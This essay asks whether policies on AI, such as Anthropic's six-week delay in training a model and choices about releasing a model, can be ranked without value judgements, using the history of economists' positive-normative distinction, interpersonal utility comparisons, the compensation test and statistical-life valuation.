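# Can AI policy be evaluated without value judgements?

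## What a value-free evaluation would be

A value-free evaluation would rank policies from better to worse without relying on any value judgement by the evaluator, including judgements about what is good or whose interests count. Economists have argued since the nineteenth century about whether an expert can scientifically produce such a ranking. The debate developed over subjects such as taxation and trade, but it applies equally to choices about artificial intelligence (AI), such as whether to release, delay or withhold a powerful model, and how much to spend on safety.

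Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a choice of this sort in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies need to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely, and announced a delay to Anthropic's own next model. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company put off pretraining, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time to strengthen its security and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour fits human values and intentions. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

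In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published the next day, Eli Lifland (2026) estimated how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts AI progress. Its modelling gave a median of two to three days, which Lifland thought slightly too low. Anthropic had delayed a training run without stopping its research, which presumably explains much of the gap between six weeks and three days. Lifland expected more from another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before the company uses each new model to help build more capable ones. If Anthropic kept to that rule throughout the coming acceleration, the median postponement would be about two weeks for full automation of AI research and about four weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work.

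Even if these estimates are exactly right, they don't settle whether the six-week delay was worth it. That would take more facts. Amodei said the purpose of the delay was better security and alignment, so days of postponement measure only one of its effects, and perhaps a minor one. An evaluation would also have to include the delay's harms, such as what customers lose by waiting and how much ground Anthropic loses to its competitors. But even someone who had all these facts would need to make judgements that can't be derived from any forecast of AI progress, such as how to weigh a smaller chance of catastrophe against benefits that arrive later, and whether a loss to Anthropic's investors matters as much as an equal gain to people who will never use the model.

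The figures put the 14-day wait ahead of the six-week delay when measured by days of postponement. That order is a ranking from better to worse only for someone who thinks later is better, as Lifland does. A patient who hopes AI will speed up the search for a cure could accept the same figures and reverse the order.

Disputes about AI policy usually mix the two kinds of disagreement. Amodei rejects a full pause in AI development, while Lifland wants one as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China. They disagree partly about facts. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Better evidence could show that one of them is wrong. They also seem to weigh things differently. Amodei weighs the risks against the benefits of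 AI and the danger of authoritarian states building it first. Lifland's primary goal is to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. It is hard to tell how much they would still disagree if they agreed on all the facts, and neither of them tries to work it out.

### Positive and normative claims

Economists distinguish positive claims from normative ones. A positive claim is about what is, was or will be the case, including what a policy would cause. "The delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days" is a positive claim, even if it is false. A normative claim, such as "Anthropic should have waited longer", is about what is good or better, or what ought to be done. Someone makes a value judgement when they endorse a normative claim, rather than just report or study it.

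The distinction is older than the terms now used for it. Colander and Su (2015), in *Making sense of economists' positive-normative distinction*, trace it to the English-speaking political economists of the nineteenth century. Nassau Senior wrote in 1836 that an economist's conclusions "do not authorize him in adding a single syllable of advice", because the economist has studied only one of the causes of the general welfare, though an important one. Senior reserved the right to advise for the writer or statesman who has considered all of them. His ban therefore rests on the economist's incomplete knowledge, and it would not apply to an economist who managed to study every relevant cause.

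John Stuart Mill, writing in 1844, distinguished science, a collection of truths, from art, a body of rules for conduct. His science of political economy dealt only with the pursuit of wealth, a restriction he knew was artificial but adopted because he saw no other way to theorise about economic life. Its conclusions therefore held only under certain assumptions, and Mill warned that a person who had studied nothing but political economy would fail when trying to apply it. Colander and Su find hardly any suggestion in his work that economics is or should be free of values. He thought that "what is" and "what ought to be" are different types of knowledge that call for different methods.

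In 1890 John Neville Keynes, the father of John Maynard Keynes, divided economics into three parts. A positive science establishes economic regularities, a normative science determines economic ideals, and an art formulates precepts. Philippe Mongin, in *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics*, credits him with introducing the positive-normative split into economics, since Senior and Mill had lumped ideals and practical advice together. In the Anthropic case, Lifland's two to three days would belong to Keynes's positive science. A standard for how much risk is worth accepting for a given benefit would belong to his normative science, and the decision to wait until January would belong to his art. Keynes expected that people would be less likely to overlook the social and ethical sides of a practical problem if economists kept them apart from the theory, and he thought economics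 alone could completely solve few practical problems.

This leaves open why an economist's advice needs anything beyond economics. One possible reason is that the adviser knows too little, in which case a larger model with more causes in it would help. Another is Hume's law, the thesis that no conclusion about what ought to be done follows from purely factual premises. If that is the obstacle, a larger model would bring the adviser no closer to a recommendation. Senior's argument is clearly about too little knowledge. Much of the twentieth-century debate centred on Hume's law instead, after Lionel Robbins borrowed the language of value from the German sociologist Max Weber in 1932.

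### Making a statement and making a judgement

Telling when an economist has made a value judgement is harder than it looks. Mongin imagines a poll that asks economists whether particular claims are value judgements. Nearly everyone would say yes to the claim that a more equal distribution of income is more just. Most would call it a matter of fact that, by the Gini coefficient, most countries distribute income less unequally than wealth. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everybody has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything, and anyone with the data can calculate it. The economists would split over the claim that people with less than five dollars a day are in poverty. Whether someone has less than five dollars a day is a fact, but "poverty" also suggests that the person has too little, and someone had to decide what amount is too little.

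Mongin sorts such cases by separating a statement from the act of judging. A statement is what a sentence means, and it is evaluative if it uses at least one evaluative term, such as "just" or "good". A person makes a judgement by sincerely asserting the statement. An actor who speaks Hamlet's lines to Horatio makes the same statement as Hamlet but does not judge anything. Mongin also imagines the chairman of a central bank who announces that raising interest rates would slow the recovery, and that this would be bad. He may privately think that a slower recovery would do some good, and say the opposite only to convince the markets that rates will stay where they are. If so, he has asserted an evaluative statement without making the corresponding value judgement.

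To find a value judgement, we therefore look for evaluative terms in the statement and then ask whether the economist means it.

Amodei's statement that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" shows why the second step matters. Calling it infeasible is a positive claim, while calling it undesirable is a normative one. Amodei makes a value judgement because he sincerely asserts the normative claim. The ABC News reporter who quoted the same words did not make a value judgement by quoting them. Lifland also quoted them, then endorsed something close to the opposite.

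According to Mongin, the standard view among economists is still that a statement is normative only if the economist who makes it also makes the value judgement, though he doubts that this rule sorts every case. On this view, a value-free evaluator could treat other people's values as data, describing what users, workers and regulators want and working out what follows. For example, the statement "A regulator who cares only about postponement will rank the 14-day wait above the six-week delay" does not endorse postponement. This approach becomes difficult when people want incompatible things and the evaluator must still produce a single ranking.

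### Three policies and three groups

To isolate that difficulty, suppose a government must decide whether a company may release a powerful new model now, only after a year of testing, or not at all. The decision affects three groups of equal size, and the members of each group agree with one another. Everyone also agrees about what each policy would cause.

| Group | Yearly income | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
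|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early users | $100,000 | Release now | Test for a year | Withhold |
| People exposed to misuse | $20,000 | Test for a year | Withhold | Release now |
| Workers | $40,000 | Withhold | Release now | Test for a year |

The early users want the model as soon as possible, but would rather wait a year than go without. The people exposed to misuse, who might be likely targets of fraud, fear an untested model most. They prefer testing to withholding because a tested model would bring them some benefits. The workers expect the model to replace them, so they want the company to withhold it. Their second choice is immediate release, because they could then draw on a retraining fund that will have closed if the company waits a year.

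Each row of the table lists a group's preferences. On Mongin's reading, to prefer one policy to another is to believe that it is preferable, while some economists define preference by what a person would choose. On either definition, an analyst can report that the workers prefer withholding without judging that withholding is best. Utility is a number assigned to each option so that the options a person prefers have higher numbers. For the early users, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 would work as well as 100, 7 and 0, because both sets put the three policies in the same order.

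A change is a Pareto improvement if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the status quo. Moving from immediate release to a year of testing is not a Pareto improvement, because the people exposed to misuse would prefer it but the early users and the workers would not. An analyst can check this from the table without making a value judgement. Claiming that a Pareto improvement makes society better off does require one.

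A social welfare function is a formula that ranks outcomes for a whole society based on its members' wellbeing or preferences. The simplest one adds up everybody's utility. If each group's first, second and third choices score 3, 2 and 1, every policy totals 6. If the early users' choices score 100, 7 and 0 instead, and the other groups' scores stay the same, immediate release wins with 103, against 11 for testing and 5 for withholding. If only the choices of the people exposed to misuse score 100, 7 and 0, testing wins with 103, against 11 for withholding and 5 for immediate release. Each group ranks the policies in the same order in all three cases. To defend one set of scores over another, the analyst needs interpersonal comparisons, which are claims that one person gains or loses more wellbeing than another. The table contains no such comparisons.

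Economists and philosophers have taken four main positions on what an analyst can properly do with a case like this. Robbins and others hold that the analyst should report what each policy would cause and leave the choice to someone else. Defenders of economic efficiency hold that comparing gains and losses by what people would pay for them is nearly neutral, because the standard is so widely acceptable. A third group wants somebody to state the values openly at the start, including how much a dollar matters to a person on $20,000 compared with a person on $100,000, so that the analyst can calculate with them. The fourth position, which Mongin defends in a moderate form, is that nobody can fully separate facts from values, so the description of the case may already contain value judgements, in a word such as "misuse".

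## The view that analysts should report consequences and leave the choice to others

An analyst who only reports what each policy would cause can help people who share almost no values. Lionel Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, illustrated this with an imaginary committee of Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. The members would probably never agree on a report about whether charging interest is moral, but they should manage at least a majority report, perhaps with Lenin dissenting, on what happens when a state regulates the discount rate. An adviser who also told them which rate to choose would put that agreement at risk, because anyone who disliked the recommendation would have a reason to distrust the adviser's facts.

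Another argument for neutrality is that years of studying markets or AI models may teach someone to predict a policy's effects, but don't make her better than anyone else at deciding whose losses matter most. If she presents such a decision as a finding, people who can't follow the calculation will defer to her on a matter where their opinion counts as much as hers. Max Weber saw this happen in German universities, and in *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics* (1917) he objected to professors who preached "in the name of science" to students who had to attend and could not contradict them. He found openly passionate professors easiest to tolerate because the audience could hear the passion and allow for it, and thought a lecturer who delivered facts and exhortation in the same cool tone was more likely to mislead.

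Weber and Robbins's rule, which Mongin calls the strong neutrality thesis, covers only economists' professional work. Both men accepted that experts could voice their own views elsewhere. Weber thought a professor could campaign in the press and at public meetings like any other citizen, and Robbins wrote that botanists may have views on the layout of gardens even though botany is not aesthetics.

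### Making a value judgement and studying one

Robbins relied on Weber's distinction between making a value judgement and studying one. In the preface to his second edition, in 1935, he told one critic that the critic would have to refute Weber first. An analyst can investigate why the workers in the three-policy example want the company to withhold its model, and what they would accept instead, without agreeing with them. Weber was impatient with critics who thought he had banned research on people's values, since the theory of marginal utility in economics depends on such research.

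He compared it with the history of science. A historian can explain how Chinese astronomers worked and what motivated them, but this does not show that their astronomy was correct. Similarly, a complete survey of what people think about AI would not show that they are right.

Weber (1904), in *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy*, explained that scientists can still say a lot about other people's aims. They can work out whether the available means would achieve an aim, and whether it makes sense to pursue it in the circumstances. They can predict side effects, so that the person pursuing the aim knows how success would harm other things he values. They can also trace the aim back to the principles behind it and check whether those are consistent. This can change people's minds, because they are often wrong about their own values. But weighing these considerations is up to the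 person who has to act, and he does it according to his conscience.

Weber's hardest case was the syndicalist, a revolutionary trade unionist whose actions are bound to fail and will provoke a reaction that hurts the workers. A social scientist can show him all this, but the evidence does not refute him if he acts to keep faith with his convictions rather than to win. An engineer who resigns from an AI company, knowing that a colleague will do the job just as well, may be in the same position.

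Weber also denied that a compromise is more scientific than the extremes. In the three-policy example, a year of testing looks like the moderate choice between immediate release and withholding. The workers like it least of the three, so an analyst who recommended it for its moderation would be siding against them.

### Scarce means and given ends

Most English-speaking economists of Robbins's time defined their subject as the study of the causes of material welfare. Robbins objected that this left out much of what they studied, such as how people divide their time between work and leisure. He defined economics as the study of human behaviour "as a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". A choice has an economic aspect when someone has several ends of differing importance, can't fully achieve them all, and could use the same time or resources for more than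 one of them. An AI company's choice of how to use its computing chips meets these conditions. The company can use them to train its next model, serve customers or run safety tests, and a chip busy with one of these jobs is not available for the others.

The definition does not favour profit over safety. Robbins concluded that economics is "entirely neutral between ends", and illustrated this with a community of pleasure-seekers whom a preacher converts to asceticism. The rent of vineyards then falls, and the rent of quarries that supply stone for churches rises. The same economic theory explains both changes, and it gives an economist no reason to call either way of life better.

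On this view, a policy is uneconomical only if it uses more scarce means than its end requires. Robbins would not let economists call a tariff on wheat uneconomical just because it makes consumers poorer, if its purpose is to secure food supplies in wartime. By the same reasoning, a critic could not call Anthropic's six-week delay uneconomical merely because it costs the company revenue. The critic would have to show that the company could have got the same security and alignment at a lower cost.

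The economist can still describe costs that the public overlooks, such as what a tariff does outside the industry it protects, and show that two aims conflict. Robbins's example was monetary policy. When conditions change at different rates in different countries, a government can't have both stable prices and stable exchange rates. A government that wants everyone to be able to download a model, but also wants to withdraw the model if it proves dangerous, has the same kind of problem, because it can't recall the copies. Robbins thought that many of the most pressing difficulties of his day arose because the same people had inconsistent aims, such as fewer imports and more trade. An economist can help them see the conflict without taking a side.

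Robbins admitted that even reporting consequences depends on one ultimate value, which is that it is desirable to know what one is choosing. Someone who preferred to act on blind impulse would have no use for an economist. This admission matters more than he allowed because, as Mongin points out, "rational" is itself an evaluative term, though not an ethical one. Separating economics from ethics would therefore not by itself rid economics of value judgements.

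### Why Robbins rejected comparisons between people

The most controversial part of the *Essay* concerned an argument for redistribution that, according to Robbins, most English economists took as axiomatic. It runs as follows:

1. The more of a good a person has, the less she values one more unit of it.
2. The same holds for income, so the richer she is, the less she values one more dollar.
3. A rich person therefore values an extra dollar less than a poor person does.
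4. Moving money from rich to poor therefore raises total utility, provided that it does not appreciably reduce production.

Robbins accepted that a person values her tenth loaf less than her first, but he denied that anything follows about how much she values a loaf compared with someone else.

Robbins argued that no scientific evidence could settle a dispute about how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. If two economists disagree about whether A prefers one good to another at certain prices, they can ask A, or offer A the choice and watch. But if they disagree about how the satisfaction A gets from £1,000 compares with the satisfaction B gets from £2,000, asking may not help, because A and B may each claim to get more from an extra pound. A blood test would not measure satisfaction, and neither person can learn by introspection what goes on in the other's mind.

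People compare one person's satisfaction with another's every day, but Robbins thought these comparisons rest on convention. For tax purposes, Western democracies assume that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. Robbins thought that if a visitor from another civilisation insisted that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste, we could call his view hateful but could not prove it wrong.

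Whether moving money from a richer person to a poorer one raises total utility depends on how strongly each of them feels gains and losses. Suppose that an extra dollar is worth half as much to a person whenever her income doubles, which economists call logarithmic utility. If both people feel gains and losses equally strongly, a dollar is worth five times as much to someone on $20,000 as to someone on $100,000, so the transfer raises total utility. But if the richer person feels everything ten times as strongly, she loses twice as much as the poorer person gains. No choice that either of them makes, even between gambles, would reveal which is true. *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart 2016), a history of the issue, opens with a passage in which William Stanley Jevons made the same point in the nineteenth century. He wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible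 than another, and that we would never discover the difference if it were uniform.

Robbins concluded that supporters of redistribution must defend it on grounds of general convenience or moral obligation, and can't present it as a result of economics. He did not conclude that redistribution is wrong. In his view, economic theory alone can't even establish that a graduated income tax does less harm than a poll tax that charges everyone the same. He added that even if economists could measure total satisfaction, it would not follow that anyone ought to increase it.

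### Are these comparisons judgements of fact?

The obvious reply is that a claim can be hard to test and still be factual. Ian Little, in *A Critique of Welfare Economics* (1950), held that comparisons of satisfaction are ordinarily empirical judgements. We judge from behaviour, expression and circumstances that one person is happier than another, much as we judge that other people have minds. John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that if two people are alike in every relevant way we can observe, it is bad scientific method to assume a hidden difference between them. By that standard, the visitor who claims a tenfold capacity for satisfaction needs evidence, and Robbins was wrong to treat the visitor's claim as no worse supported than ours.

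Yew-Kwang Ng, in *Value Judgments and Economists' Role in Policy Recommendation* (1972), called such comparisons subjective judgements of fact. They are judgements of fact because they concern what is the case, and subjective because informed people can disagree about the same evidence with no decisive test to settle the matter. Ng thought economists were better qualified than most people to make such judgements when they relate closely to economics.

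This reply seems right that comparisons between people's wellbeing aren't in themselves value judgements. A cruel person could agree that a beggar suffers more from losing a dollar than a banker does, and be pleased about it. He would accept the comparison without endorsing any claim about what is good. Robbins showed at most that economists can't verify such comparisons, and he was too quick to infer that they are normative. But the analyst still needs a number, and Harsanyi's principle works best for people who are very alike, while policies often affect people who differ in age, health and culture as well as income. She also has to decide what to compare, since one person may feel more pleasure while another gets more of what she wants. Choosing which of these counts as wellbeing looks like a value judgement.

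Economists have never settled whether comparisons of utility between people belong to scientific economics. Drakopoulos (1989), in *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, distinguishes economists who thought they did from those who considered the comparisons normative but accepted them as a basis for policy. Robbins later came close to the second view. In a short 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he called the practical implications of his differences with his critics "very slender". An article on Mises Wire points out that he did not dismiss the comparisons as meaningless in that comment. He described himself as a provisional utilitarian in politics, meaning that as a first approximation he would count each person as one and ask what produced the most happiness.

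He had already complained in the 1935 preface that critics thought he wanted economists to do no more than primly diagnose each policy's effects. He wrote that an economist who is only an economist, and not a genius at it, is "a pretty poor fish". He also didn't object to calculating national income, which also depends on conventions, as long as economists knew when they were recording facts and when they were evaluating them. His position is thus less restrictive than its reputation suggests. An economist may compare people and recommend a tax, as long as she doesn't present the whole argument as science.

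### Wolfers on AI safety and on sharing the gains

The economist Justin Wolfers drew a line much like Robbins's in September 2026. On 23 September, in his newsletter Platypus Economics, he set out to show that economists have a lot to say about AI safety. He began with airbags, which cost Americans about $6 billion a year and prevent about 5,000 deaths, or $1.2 million per life saved. To judge whether that is worthwhile, he used the value of a statistical life, which is the total that a group of people would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, the value is $10 million, close to the figure the US government uses. At that value, the deaths airbags prevent are worth about $50 billion a year.

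Wolfers then applied a framework from the growth economist Chad Jones to a powerful AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe. After 40 years, people would be about 45 times richer if they survived, but the chance of a catastrophe by then would be about one in three. He found this gamble worth taking under logarithmic utility, but terrible if extra wealth eventually stops improving life much. AI might also save lives through medical advances, which complicates the calculation. He concluded that society should spend a lot more on AI safety.

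Five days later, Wolfers (2026), in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, gave a very different kind of answer to a question about how to share the gains from AI. He replied that the word "should" makes the question one of ethics rather than economics, and that his PhD gives him no additional authority in ethics. He said he would not be happy with a future in which a few Americans are very rich and most are barely getting by, but offered this as one vote among many. He also warned against accepting an outcome because the market produced it: "A market creates an equilibrium, not a moral judgement." Robbins had written almost the same thing: "Equilibrium is just equilibrium."

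But "how much should we spend on safety?" contains the same "should". Wolfers could answer that his first calculation used the public's values, because the value of a statistical life reflects what people would pay to reduce their own risks. That is a good defence as long as each person trades her own money against her own safety, but it doesn't cover adding the results together, which requires deciding to count a dollar or a death equally whoever bears it.

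The AI bet raises this problem more sharply, because the people who bear the risk are not always the ones who gain. Someone aged 80 today faces the yearly risk of catastrophe but will almost certainly not live to be 45 times richer. Whether the bet is worth taking therefore depends partly on how much her losses matter compared with the gains of people who are now children, which is a question about distribution. In the second post, Wolfers said that he did not care whether some people lost trillions of dollars in 2026, because the stakes of AI are so much larger. He may be right, but he was also weighing some people's losses against other people's gains.

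So the first calculation was no more neutral than the question about sharing. A strictly neutral version of the airbag example would stop at $1.2 million per life saved and leave legislators to decide whether that is a good price. Robbins would also have let Wolfers judge whether the price is good, as long as he made the judgement conditional on stated values. Wolfers did this for part of the AI calculation, when he showed how the answer changes with the assumption about wealth and wellbeing. Conditional results can be very useful. Airbags are worth the cost to anyone who values an avoided death at more than $1.2 million, and the government's figure is about eight times that, so people with quite different values can agree that airbags are worthwhile.

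### When nobody has stated the end precisely

Advice in the form "if you want this, do that" needs a precisely stated end. Robbins assumed that economists take ends "as given in scales of relative valuation", meaning that they know how much of one thing people would give up to get more of another. A shopper reveals something like this when she buys bread instead of cake. A government asking for advice about AI is more likely to supply a phrase, such as "safe release", that leaves these trade-offs unspecified.

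Weber had seen the difficulty before Robbins wrote. He imagined a discussion in which everyone agrees in advance that the propertied class should pay for a larger army, and that only the means are open to debate. He wrote that in almost every such case, each person turns out to have understood the supposedly clear end differently. People may also want the same end for different reasons, which affects what means they will accept. In his 1904 essay he had gone further, arguing that what makes a problem one of social policy is that nobody can solve it by technical reasoning from settled ends, because the ends are part of the dispute.

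Suppose ministers ask an analyst for the cheapest way to release a model safely. She needs to know what chance of serious harm they will accept, which harms count, whether harms abroad count, how many years to look ahead, and how certain she must be. If each of these five questions has three plausible answers, the request has 243 possible meanings, and different meanings may favour different policies. She can ask the ministers which they intended, but they may never have thought about these questions, or may have agreed on the word "safely" only because each of them understood it differently. If she instead reports results for a few of the meanings, she has to choose which ones to include.

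For a similar reason, Witztum (2011) argues in *Ethics and the Science of Economics* that analysing means while ignoring ends is less neutral than it looks. Robbins set the ends aside by concentrating on minimising costs, but an analyst can't add up the costs until she knows which losses count. In the three-policy example, a year of testing might be the cheapest way to meet the ministers' standard of safety, but the retraining fund will have closed by the end of that year. If nobody had told the analyst to count that loss, her report would leave out the workers' main reason for preferring immediate release to testing.

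## The view that economic efficiency is a nearly neutral standard

Many economists accepted Robbins's point that science can't compare one person's satisfaction with another's, but still wanted to tell governments which policies were better. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Hicks (1939) admitted that not long before, he too would have left recommendations out of economic science. He had come to think that leaving them out gave economists an excuse to avoid live issues and was "very conducive to the euthanasia of our science".

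Hicks compared each person's preferences to a thermometer. An economist measuring how well a policy serves a society has many thermometers, all working on different principles. He could replace them with his own idea of what is good, but Hicks left that to prophets and social reformers. He could average them, but that requires weights, and Hicks saw no reason to prefer one set to another, even equal weights. The remaining option was to look for changes that are improvements under any weighting. Economists call this standard efficiency, meaning how well an economy satisfies people's own preferences with the resources it has.

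### Changes that nobody opposes

The Pareto criterion counts a change as an improvement if it makes at least one person better off and no one worse off. Because no one loses, an analyst can apply it without weighing one person's gains against another's losses. It covers much of ordinary economic life. Econlib's *The Poverty of Social Choice* points out that every trade in a free market makes both parties better off. The article also notes that the criterion ignores distribution, since it favours a change that benefits only a super-billionaire and leaves everyone else unaffected.

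Trades also affect people who take no part in them. When an AI company sells a subscription, the company and the customer both expect to gain, but if the customer uses the model for fraud, the victim loses.

Almost no AI policy meets the Pareto criterion. In the three-policy example, at least one group opposes each of the six possible moves from one policy to another. Real policies affect millions of people, and a single objector is enough for a policy to fail. Anthropic's six-week delay fails because some customers wanted the model sooner, and cancelling the delay would fail because Lifland, among others, wants AI companies to slow down. Hicks saw that the problem was general, since most economic reforms change prices, and any price change helps people on one side of the market and hurts people on the other. A government that waited for Pareto improvements would in practice keep whatever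 policy it already had, even though the criterion doesn't rank the status quo above the alternatives.

### Compensation that nobody has to pay

Nicholas Kaldor suggested a way around this in 1939, a few months before Hicks's article. His example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper but hurt landlords. Roy Harrod had argued that the community's gain exceeded the landlords' loss only if one treated everyone affected as in some sense equal. Kaldor thought this comparison was unnecessary. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, Allan Feldman's entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, quotes his argument that the economist need only show that the rest of the community would still be better off after fully compensating everyone who lost. Kaldor considered whether to pay the landlords a political question, on which the economist had no special authority.

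A change passes the compensation test if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. Economists also call such a change a potential Pareto improvement, because it would be a Pareto improvement if the winners did compensate the losers.

Suppose the government in the three-policy example plans to test the model for a year and is considering immediate release instead. The move is worth $900 to each early user and $100 to each worker, and it costs each person exposed to misuse $600, meaning that $600 would leave that person as well off as under testing. The groups are of equal size, so the analyst can take one person from each:

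$900 + $100 − $600 = +$400

The move passes because the early user could give the exposed person $600 and keep $300, the worker would keep $100, and nobody would be worse off.

Cost-benefit analysis applies this test in practice. The analyst estimates people's willingness to pay for a policy's benefits, or to avoid its harms, and compares the total with the policy's costs. Bromley (1989), in *The Poverty of Efficiency*, traces the practice in the United States to flood-control legislation of the 1930s, which allowed public works if the benefits "to whomsoever they may accrue" exceeded the costs. Congress thus decided that who received the benefits didn't matter for this purpose.

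### The case for adding up dollars

People's preferences, and how much they would pay to satisfy them, are facts that an analyst can record without sharing those preferences. She doesn't replace their ideas of a good life with her own or a minister's.

Unlike satisfaction, money provides a common measure. Feldman calls it an axiom of modern economics that money is observable, measurable and comparable between people. Anyone can check whether Adam would pay five times as much for something as Eve would.

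Some people lose from an efficient policy, but Hicks argued in 1941 that almost everyone would probably gain in the long run if a society consistently chose such policies. Suppose someone is affected by 100 separate policies, and each has an even chance of bringing her $900 or costing her $600. On average she ends up $15,000 ahead, and the chance that she loses overall is about 2%. If anyone who stood to lose could veto a policy, she would avoid the $600 losses but would also miss the $900 gains. Before she knew which policies would hurt her, she might well choose to live under the compensation test.

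Arnold Harberger offered a more modest defence in 1971. He wanted economists to have a shared professional standard, and proposed that they normally add up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. In a passage that Bromley quotes, he compared the economist to a highway engineer, who can apply professional standards to the thickness of a road but not to the beauty of the scenery. Harberger accepted that the distribution of income might be exceedingly important, but he thought economists had no expertise that would lead them to agree about it. He therefore thought that when they discussed it, they should make clear that they were stepping outside their profession.

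Adding up dollars is a convention, but it is arguably a nearly neutral one, because people with very different politics can apply it to the same figures and get the same answer.

### What the $400 leaves out

In the example, nobody actually pays the exposed person, who is $600 worse off. Hicks was uneasy about such cases. He wrote that reforms had usually gone through without compensation, so that economic progress had accumulated "a roll of victims". He didn't think governments should always compensate them, because he regarded that as a question of distribution, on which people's interests conflict. But he advised economists to do more than check that the sum of gains and losses is positive. He wanted them to consider each reform together with some way of compensating the losers, and not to endorse it until they had judged the effects of both.

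Defenders reply that paying compensation is expensive. Schmitz and Zerbe (2008), in *Scitovsky Reversals and Efficiency Criteria in Policy Analysis*, warn that these costs can be large and that trying to pay could spoil a highly desirable project. In the example, if it costs more than $400 to find each exposed person and deliver the money, compensation would use up the whole gain. That is a good reason not to pay, but it is also a reason to doubt that the move passes the test, because the winners could not compensate the losers and still come out ahead.

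The long-run argument also has a weak point in assuming that gains and losses fall at random. Someone on the losing side of all 100 policies loses $60,000. Poorer people have some reason to expect this, because willingness to pay depends on income. The early user's $900 is 0.9% of her $100,000 income, while the exposed person's $600 is 3% of a $20,000 income. If the exposed person also earned $100,000 and still valued the harm at 3% of income, the loss would be $3,000 and the sum would be −$2,000. The move would then fail, even though the model, the risk of fraud and the share of income at stake were unchanged.

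Hicks refused to average people's satisfactions because he saw no reason to choose one set of weights over another, but counting every dollar equally is also a choice of weights. Some analysts use different ones. In *An Axiomatic Framework for Cost–Benefit Analysis*, Karapakula (2021) multiplies a population's willingness to pay by a "policymaker's subjective scaling factor" before comparing policies. Weights based on income are a more systematic version of the same idea.

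Many economists would rather leave the dollars unweighted and let the tax system deal with inequality. A theorem of welfare economics gives this some support. Under idealised conditions, competitive markets can reach any efficient outcome, however equal or unequal, if the government first makes suitable lump-sum transfers (Hands, 2013, *Mark Blaug on the normativity of welfare economics*). It then makes sense to choose the policy with the largest total and share out the gains separately. But this argument supports releasing the model only if the government also makes the transfers.

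The sum also depends on which policy is already in place. Suppose the exposed person would pay at most $600 to prevent immediate release, but would demand at least $1,200 to put up with it. Such gaps are common, partly because a person can't pay more than she has. If the current policy is to test for a year, a move to immediate release fails, because the winners gain $1,000 and would owe $1,200. If the current policy is immediate release, a move to testing also fails, because the exposed person would pay only $600 and the other two would want at least $1,000. To get a single answer, somebody has to decide whether the exposed person is entitled to testing or has to buy it.

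### Putting a value on deaths

Some of the harms people fear from AI are deaths, which a cost-benefit analyst must also express in dollars. To do this, she looks at what people pay for small reductions in risk, for example when they buy safer cars or turn down higher wages for dangerous work. This gives the value of a statistical life that Wolfers used to judge airbags. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death. The figure is an exchange rate between money and small risks, so it doesn't imply that anyone would accept certain death for $10 million.

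If people pay for safety in proportion to their incomes, strictly applying willingness to pay would value an early user's life at five times an exposed person's. American agencies generally avoid this by applying one average figure to everyone, which is easier to defend as fair than as efficient.

The method has more serious trouble with a risk to everyone at once. Suppose there is a 1-in-100,000 chance that an AI system kills all of the same 100,000 people together, and otherwise nobody dies. Each person's own risk is unchanged and the expected number of deaths is still one, so the method again gives $10 million. But when the risks are separate, more than a handful of deaths is very unlikely and the survivors can look after the victims' children, whereas here there would be no survivors. If each person's $100 reflects only her own wish to stay alive, the total leaves out whatever she would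 pay to protect her family, her country or later generations.

Another problem is that the exchange rate holds only for small risks. In the gamble that Wolfers described, the chance of catastrophe over 40 years was about one in three. At $10 million per statistical life, removing that risk would be worth about $3.3 million to each person, which is more than most people could ever pay. Someone asked to accept the risk might refuse any sum, since money is of little use to her if she dies. The compensation test also fails, because after a catastrophe that kills everyone, nobody is left to pay or receive compensation, and no later policies can even out the losses.

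A defender can answer part of this. Most decisions change the risk of extinction only slightly. An extra safety test that lowers it by 1 in 100,000 gives each person a small reduction in risk, so the exchange rate still applies. Analysts can also ask people what they would pay to protect everyone, not just themselves. If 8 billion people would each pay $100 for that reduction, it is worth $800 billion. But analysts can't ask people who don't exist yet, and people on very low incomes wouldn't actually pay $100, so analysts have to decide what figure to use instead.

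### When a change and its reversal both pass

Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that the compensation test has a logical flaw, because a move from one situation to another and the move back can both pass it. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) discusses a simple case by the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Two people, here called Adam and Eve, would each rather have one unit of wheat and one of cotton than two units of either.

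| | Before the project | After the project |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2 wheat | 1 wheat |
| Eve | 1 cotton | 2 cotton |

The project passes because Eve could give Adam one unit of cotton. She would have one unit left, as she had before the project, and he would have one of each good, which he prefers to two units of wheat. Once the project has happened, a proposal to undo it passes too. Adam would get his second unit of wheat back and could give it to Eve. He would then have one unit of wheat, as he had under the project, and she would have one of each good, which she prefers to two units of cotton.

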